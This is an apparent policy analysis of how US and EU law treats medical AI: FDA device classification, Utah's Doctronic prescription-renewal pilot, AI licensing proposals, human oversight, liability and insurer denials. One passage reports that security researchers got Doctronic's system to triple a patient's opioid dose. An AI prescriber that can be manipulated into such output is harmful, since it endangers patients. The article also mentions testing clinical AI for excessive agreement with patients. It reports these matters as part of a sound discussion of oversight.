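| Ranks treatment options, using the diagnosis in a cardiologist's report | Doctor | Exempt, if she can review the basis |
| Ranks the same options | Patient | Device, though the FDA may choose not to enforce its rules |
| Detects atrial fibrillation in the patch's signal | Doctor | Device, because it analyses a pattern |
| Estimates his future risk of a heart attack or stroke from his weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Doctor | The FDA does not intend to enforce its rules |
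| Estimates the same risk for the next 24 hours | Doctor | Device, because the decision is urgent |

Suppose the vendor adds a button that sends the ranked options to the man as well as to his doctor. The list is the same, but the exemption doesn't cover sending it to him, because he is not a health professional. This is reasonable, since he usually can't check the list against clinical guidelines. Before forwarding an output to anyone other than the doctor, the clinic should therefore ask the vendor which recipients it designed and tested the software for.

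Software can also count as a medical device because its output is urgent. Under the FDA's guidance, an alert for sepsis or stroke is a device function even if the software uses only ordinary medical records and alerts a professional.

Classifying a product as a medical device doesn't mean that the FDA has reviewed it or must review it before sale. The agency has said it won't enforce its requirements for some low-risk functions. In 2024, according to MedTech Dive, the glucose sensor maker Dexcom added a feature that uses generative AI to give people personalised wellness recommendations. Dexcom said it didn't need to submit the feature for review before release.

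### The FDA's ideas for generative AI

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, with comments due by 19 October. The paper is not draft guidance, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) suggests that formal policy could be months or years away.

Under the paper's approach, risk would depend on how serious a wrong output would be and how independently the software acts. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* lists four levels of independence: non-directive, action directing, action taking with a professional's supervision, and fully autonomous. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) gives the example of a score for the risk of a future heart attack, which is non-directive, while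 telling a patient to seek emergency care is more directive. The third level could be augmentation or automation, depending on whether the professional considers each action before it happens. Like most such scales, this one has no level for monitoring.

The FDA is also considering whether to compare a device with a reference clinician doing the same task. According to Digital Health Insights, the agency might test the clinician and the software as a team, or the software alone, depending on the intended use. A vendor that moved its product from augmentation to automation would then need new evidence. This would be an improvement, because a team's results are weak evidence of how the software performs by itself.

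RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the FDA would evaluate the final device as people will use it, not an isolated component. That works well if one company sells the whole chain. But if the patch, the classifier and the dispatch software come from three companies, each product could pass its own evaluation without anyone testing them together.

### What Utah can and cannot set aside

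Doctronic's software has no medical license, but under the company's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the state's licensing division promises not to enforce certain rules during the pilot as long as the company keeps to the agreement. Those rules include the ban on unlicensed practice and some telehealth duties, such as making medical records available to patients. The division also won't enforce specified conduct rules against a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on AI renewals, as long as the clinician relies on the software and has no direct contact with the patient. Either the Office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time, which also ends these protections.

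The protection covers only the renewals described in the agreement. Within weeks of the launch, security researchers got Doctronic's system to triple a patient's opioid dose, according to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*. The waiver wouldn't cover such a prescription, because the pilot excludes controlled substances and dose changes.

Utah can't waive federal law. Under the agreement, Doctronic remains subject to it and must obtain any federal permits it needs. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, raised the same issue about Nolla's acne pilot in ASCO AI in Oncology. She asked whether Nolla's software is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed and received FDA permission before the pilot began. She also questioned whether AI may prescribe at all or whether only licensed humans may.

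The exemption for decision support seems not to apply to Nolla's software, which suggests an answer to the first of Gerke's questions. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images. Nolla's software analyses photographs of the face, and the FDA's guidance counts any image that software analyses for a medical purpose as a medical image. Being outside the exemption does not by itself determine whether the software needs review before sale.

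Bressman (2026) argues in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* that Doctronic's AI prescription renewals meet the definition of a device in the FDA's own guidance. Utah and Doctronic maintain that prescribing is the practice of medicine, which states regulate. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* quotes Senator Kirk Cullimore, who sponsored the law behind the waivers, on the principle of "doctor, not device", in which automation supports people instead of replacing them. This principle fits the first stage, in which a physician approves each renewal, better than the later stages.

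The FDA has signalled that it won't intervene, but this gives Doctronic less security than a formal clearance would. The agency could reverse its position, and its leadership has already changed since the pilot began. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought FDA permission, according to PYMNTS.

### Licensing software as a prescriber

Representative David Schweikert introduced H.R. 238, the *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, in January 2025. The bill would let AI qualify as a practitioner eligible to prescribe drugs if the state authorised the AI and the FDA approved, cleared or authorised it. A waiver like Utah's might meet the first condition but not the second. The latest action listed on Modern Action is the bill's referral to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January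 2027.

Bressman sees the bill as a sign that the law is at best unsettled, since Congress would hardly need to permit something already legal. But the bill's stated purpose is to "clarify" that AI can qualify, so supporters could argue that it would only confirm what the law already allows. The bill hasn't left committee, so it is weak evidence for either view.

Bressman would rather license clinical AI, because generative models do many different tasks and resemble clinicians more than conventional devices. A national body would define the skills that AI must demonstrate, test for problems such as invented facts and excessive agreement with the patient, and keep checking after granting a licence. He compares the present situation with American medicine before 1910, when training standards varied widely. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Perrone (2026) reports that a five-member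 board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversees the Doctronic pilot in Utah.

Continued testing is the strongest part of Bressman's proposal. A single broad licence would be harder to justify. A doctor's licence covers many tasks partly because society trusts doctors to recognise what they can't do and refer the patient elsewhere, and current AI systems are often poor at this. A licence for named tasks, patients and settings would fit the evidence better. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* also reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

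### Human oversight in Europe

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

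Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, a hospital could automate a medical task without having a person approve each decision, provided someone could supervise the system and intervene. Oversight would need to be stricter for systems with greater risk or autonomy. A stop button would be hard to defend as effective oversight if nobody was monitoring the system.

AI in a medical device is generally high-risk under the EU's AI Act if device law requires an independent body to assess the product. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires this assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Europe has no equivalent of the US exemption for advice that a professional can review, so the software that ranks treatments for the man's doctor would probably need an independent assessment. If the software sent the list to the man, the manufacturer would also have to show that it was safe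 for patients to use.

The Act also lists some systems as high-risk whether or not they are medical devices, including systems that classify emergency calls, set priorities for ambulances or triage emergency patients. A different part of the Act can therefore apply when a clinic hands a patient over to an ambulance service.

As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act's duties were to start in August 2026 for dispatch systems and August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. A month later, it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of the high-risk duties would no longer apply to them directly. A hospital should confirm the current dates with its lawyers before it signs a contract that depends on them.

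### Who is liable under each mode

In augmentation, the clinician makes the decision, so a US malpractice case would normally depend on whether she acted as a reasonably careful colleague would have. Following bad advice from the AI doesn't excuse her if she should have recognised the mistake. As AI tools become standard, ignoring good advice could also count against her. Her employer may share the liability, and so may the developer if the software was defective. But the developer can argue that a professional was supposed to check the output, and US courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product in liability law.

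In automation, no clinician has made a decision that a court could judge, so the patient's claim is more likely to be against the developer for a defect, or against the organisation that chose, configured and supervised the software. A doctor who reviews a sample of cases afterwards might be liable for carelessness in that review, but is unlikely to be liable for cases outside the sample.

In monitoring mode, the clinician is responsible for what she does after receiving feedback. A hospital could also face a claim if its software repeatedly reported that a doctor was missing fractures and nobody acted. Such a claim might be hard to prove because many US states keep some quality-review records out of malpractice trials.

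These rules give hospitals and vendors a reason to label a task "augmentation" even when the software makes nearly all the decisions. The doctor who reviews 120 drafts an hour would carry most of the legal risk for work she had no time to check. It would be fairer for courts to also consider how much time and information the hospital gave her.

### Doctronic's disclaimer

A company can try to avoid liability for an automated task through its terms of service. Doctronic's terms stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and that its services create no doctor–patient relationship. They also capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. $200 would cover almost none of the losses of a patient who had a brain haemorrhage after an unsuitable anticoagulant renewal.

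In its May 2026 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing the malpractice disclaimer entirely. It also proposed that the denial of a doctor–patient relationship and the cap on damages no longer apply to AI renewals. The Office reasoned that Doctronic was in effect exercising the clinical judgement that exposes doctors to malpractice claims.

This argument is strong because the company's two positions were hard to reconcile. Doctronic told regulators that prescribing was the practice of medicine, which would place it outside the FDA's authority, but told patients that they had no doctor-patient relationship, on which a malpractice claim normally depends. If both positions had held, patients would have had neither the protection of FDA device review nor the usual remedy against a doctor.

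The original agreement already preserved injured people's right to sue, but it didn't expressly override the terms of service. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) had pointed out in March that the disclaimer left accountability for errors unclear. Utah's promise not to discipline the named prescriber also doesn't stop a patient from suing her over a renewal she never saw.

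### Chains with several owners

Liability is least settled when several organisations each run part of a care pathway. Suppose a patient wears a heart-monitoring patch, and the patch company's software discards a recording of a dangerous rhythm. Another company's classifier then labels the case as routine, and the clinic books an appointment for the following week. If the patient has a cardiac arrest before then, each organisation can blame another, and the patient or their family may not have access to the records that show where the mistake began.

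A contract can settle how the organisations share the cost, but it usually can't remove a patient's claim against a party that didn't sign it with him. The clinic should therefore require each company to keep logs, cooperate with investigations and carry insurance. The shared alert number described earlier would also help investigators.

A new EU directive on product liability should make such claims easier. It explicitly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If several companies are liable for the same harm, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive covers manufacturers and certain suppliers, so claims that a hospital supervised the software badly still depend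 on national law.

### When an insurer's software decides

Insurance software is ecosystem-level, but it can overrule a clinical decision without advising the clinician. Suppose the man's doctor orders a heart scan and his insurer's software classifies it as medically unnecessary. The doctor still thinks the scan is needed, but the man won't get it unless he can pay for it himself.

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, forbids health insurers to let AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified professional must make that decision after considering the patient's circumstances. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover many older Americans, also require an appropriate professional to review any denial based on medical necessity. These plans can use an algorithm to assist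 with the decision, but they must consider the individual patient.

These rules still allow software to approve care by itself, but not to deny it. This makes sense because a mistaken approval mostly costs the insurer money, while a mistaken denial can leave a patient untreated. Other automated tasks could follow the same pattern, but it wouldn't suit prescribing, where approving an unsuitable drug may be the more dangerous mistake.

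A law that requires a professional's signature doesn't guarantee that anyone considers the case. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. Regulators who want such laws to work should ask insurers for review times and for the share of denials that patients overturn on appeal.

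The EU AI Act classifies software that assesses risk or sets prices for individuals' health insurance as high-risk, so the duty of human oversight applies to it too.

### Must a physician approve each action?

The American Medical Association wants physicians to stay involved in decisions about patients. It has warned that "prescription renewals aren't routine checkboxes", PYMNTS reports. Its October 2026 framework would base AI's authority on evidence, so the dispute seems to be partly about how much evidence is enough.

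Neal and Vinod Khosla argue that AI working alone will outperform doctors. According to Medical Economics, they cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while twenty internists did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. They also cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that combining people with AI improved results when the people were better on their own but worsened them when the AI was. Neal Khosla runs an AI primary-care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI, which is a reason to check their evidence carefully.

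Like the earlier diagnostic studies, this evidence doesn't show that software can interview a patient at home or that it should choose how much risk the patient takes. The separate argument from access requires AI only to be better than no treatment, not better than a good doctor. RealClearHealth's *The FDA’s AI Double-Talk* (2026) reports that over 40 million people in rural America don't have enough primary-care staff nearby.

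The AMA's case is therefore most convincing where a physician is available and learns something by seeing the patient, while the case for automation is strongest for narrow tasks with good evidence and long waits. A legislature could allow software to perform those tasks without a physician's prior approval if the company accepts liability for its decisions and carries enough insurance to pay for its mistakes, terms that a company confident in its software should be willing to accept.
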